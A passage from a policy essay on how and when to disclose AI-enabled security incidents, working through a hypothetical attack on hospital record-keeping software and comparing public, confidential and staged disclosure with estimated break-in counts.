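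An AI emergency declaration could likewise say which systems need protection and what to do, but leave out the prompts and tools that an attacker used. However, people are less likely to act on a vague warning. In a 1990 review of research on disaster warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen emphasized that a warning should be specific about the danger, the place, the time and what people should do. "Install this update by Friday" meets much of that standard without explaining the attack. But officials will find it harder to persuade a hospital to switch off an important system if they will not say why.

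Withholding information can also protect a developer that ignored earlier warnings about its model, or a government that knew about an attack and kept quiet. Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a secret protects the public or the company. An international body could let independent investigators see all the evidence and set a publication date that the developer cannot veto. Their report could explain who knew about the danger, when they knew and what they did, even if the method has to stay secret permanently.

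### One AI incident, handled three ways

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find an unknown flaw in record-keeping software that 4,000 hospitals use. They have broken into hospitals in two countries and are breaking into ten more hospitals each day. The software's maker needs until day 10 to release a fix. Until then, a hospital can block the attack by turning off remote access, but this slows its work. The AI developer discovers the attack and informs an international body on day 1.

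*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that an incident justifies escalation before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and the damage. This incident plausibly qualifies. The developer can see how the criminals are using its model, but only the hospitals can see what happens to their patients and records.

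The body could make a full public declaration on day 1. It could instead send a confidential alert to 20 organizations, including the software's maker, other AI developers and national cybersecurity agencies, and say nothing in public. Or it could combine the two in stages:

- on day 1, it sends the confidential alert
- on day 3, it tells hospitals to turn off remote access, without explaining the flaw or mentioning AI
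- on day 10, it declares an emergency as the fix comes out
- on day 100, independent investigators publish their report

| Who learns | Public declaration | Confidential alert | Staged combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker and AI developers | Everything announced, on day 1 | Technical details, on day 1 | Technical details, on day 1 |
| Hospitals | How to protect themselves, on day 1 | That they should install a fix, on day 10 | How to protect themselves, on day 3 |
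| The criminals | That defenders have noticed, on day 1 | The same, on day 10 | The same, on day 3 |
| Possible copycats | That AI can find a flaw in this software, on day 1 | Clues from the fix, on day 10 | That the software has a flaw, on day 3; AI's role, on day 10 |
| The public and investors | That there is an AI emergency, on day 1 | Perhaps nothing | That hospitals are at risk, on day 3; AI's role, on day 10; the developer's conduct, on day 100 |

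The confidential alert leaves hospitals exposed for nine days, during which the criminals break into 90 more. If a declaration with a full public explanation leads 80% of hospitals to turn off remote access, it prevents 72 of these break-ins. If only 50% respond to the vaguer notice on day 3, the staged approach prevents 35. Withholding the explanation and waiting two days allows 37 more break-ins. The staged approach is better only if the full declaration would lead copycats to carry out more than 37 extra attacks before the fix arrives.

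That is possible if AI lets people with little skill work from a general idea, but nobody has good data on how often it happens. Two days might be too long to wait if the criminals were shutting down intensive care units instead of copying records. The body should also write its public notice on day 1, because there is roughly a one in five chance that one of the 20 organizations will leak the alert before day 10.

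Delaying a declaration is easier to justify when the public could do nothing useful with the news. If someone stole a dangerous AI model's weights, an immediate declaration could attract buyers without helping anyone protect themselves, so investigators might reasonably keep the theft confidential for longer. They would still need a deadline for telling the public, because the developer that failed to protect the weights would have the most to gain from silence.
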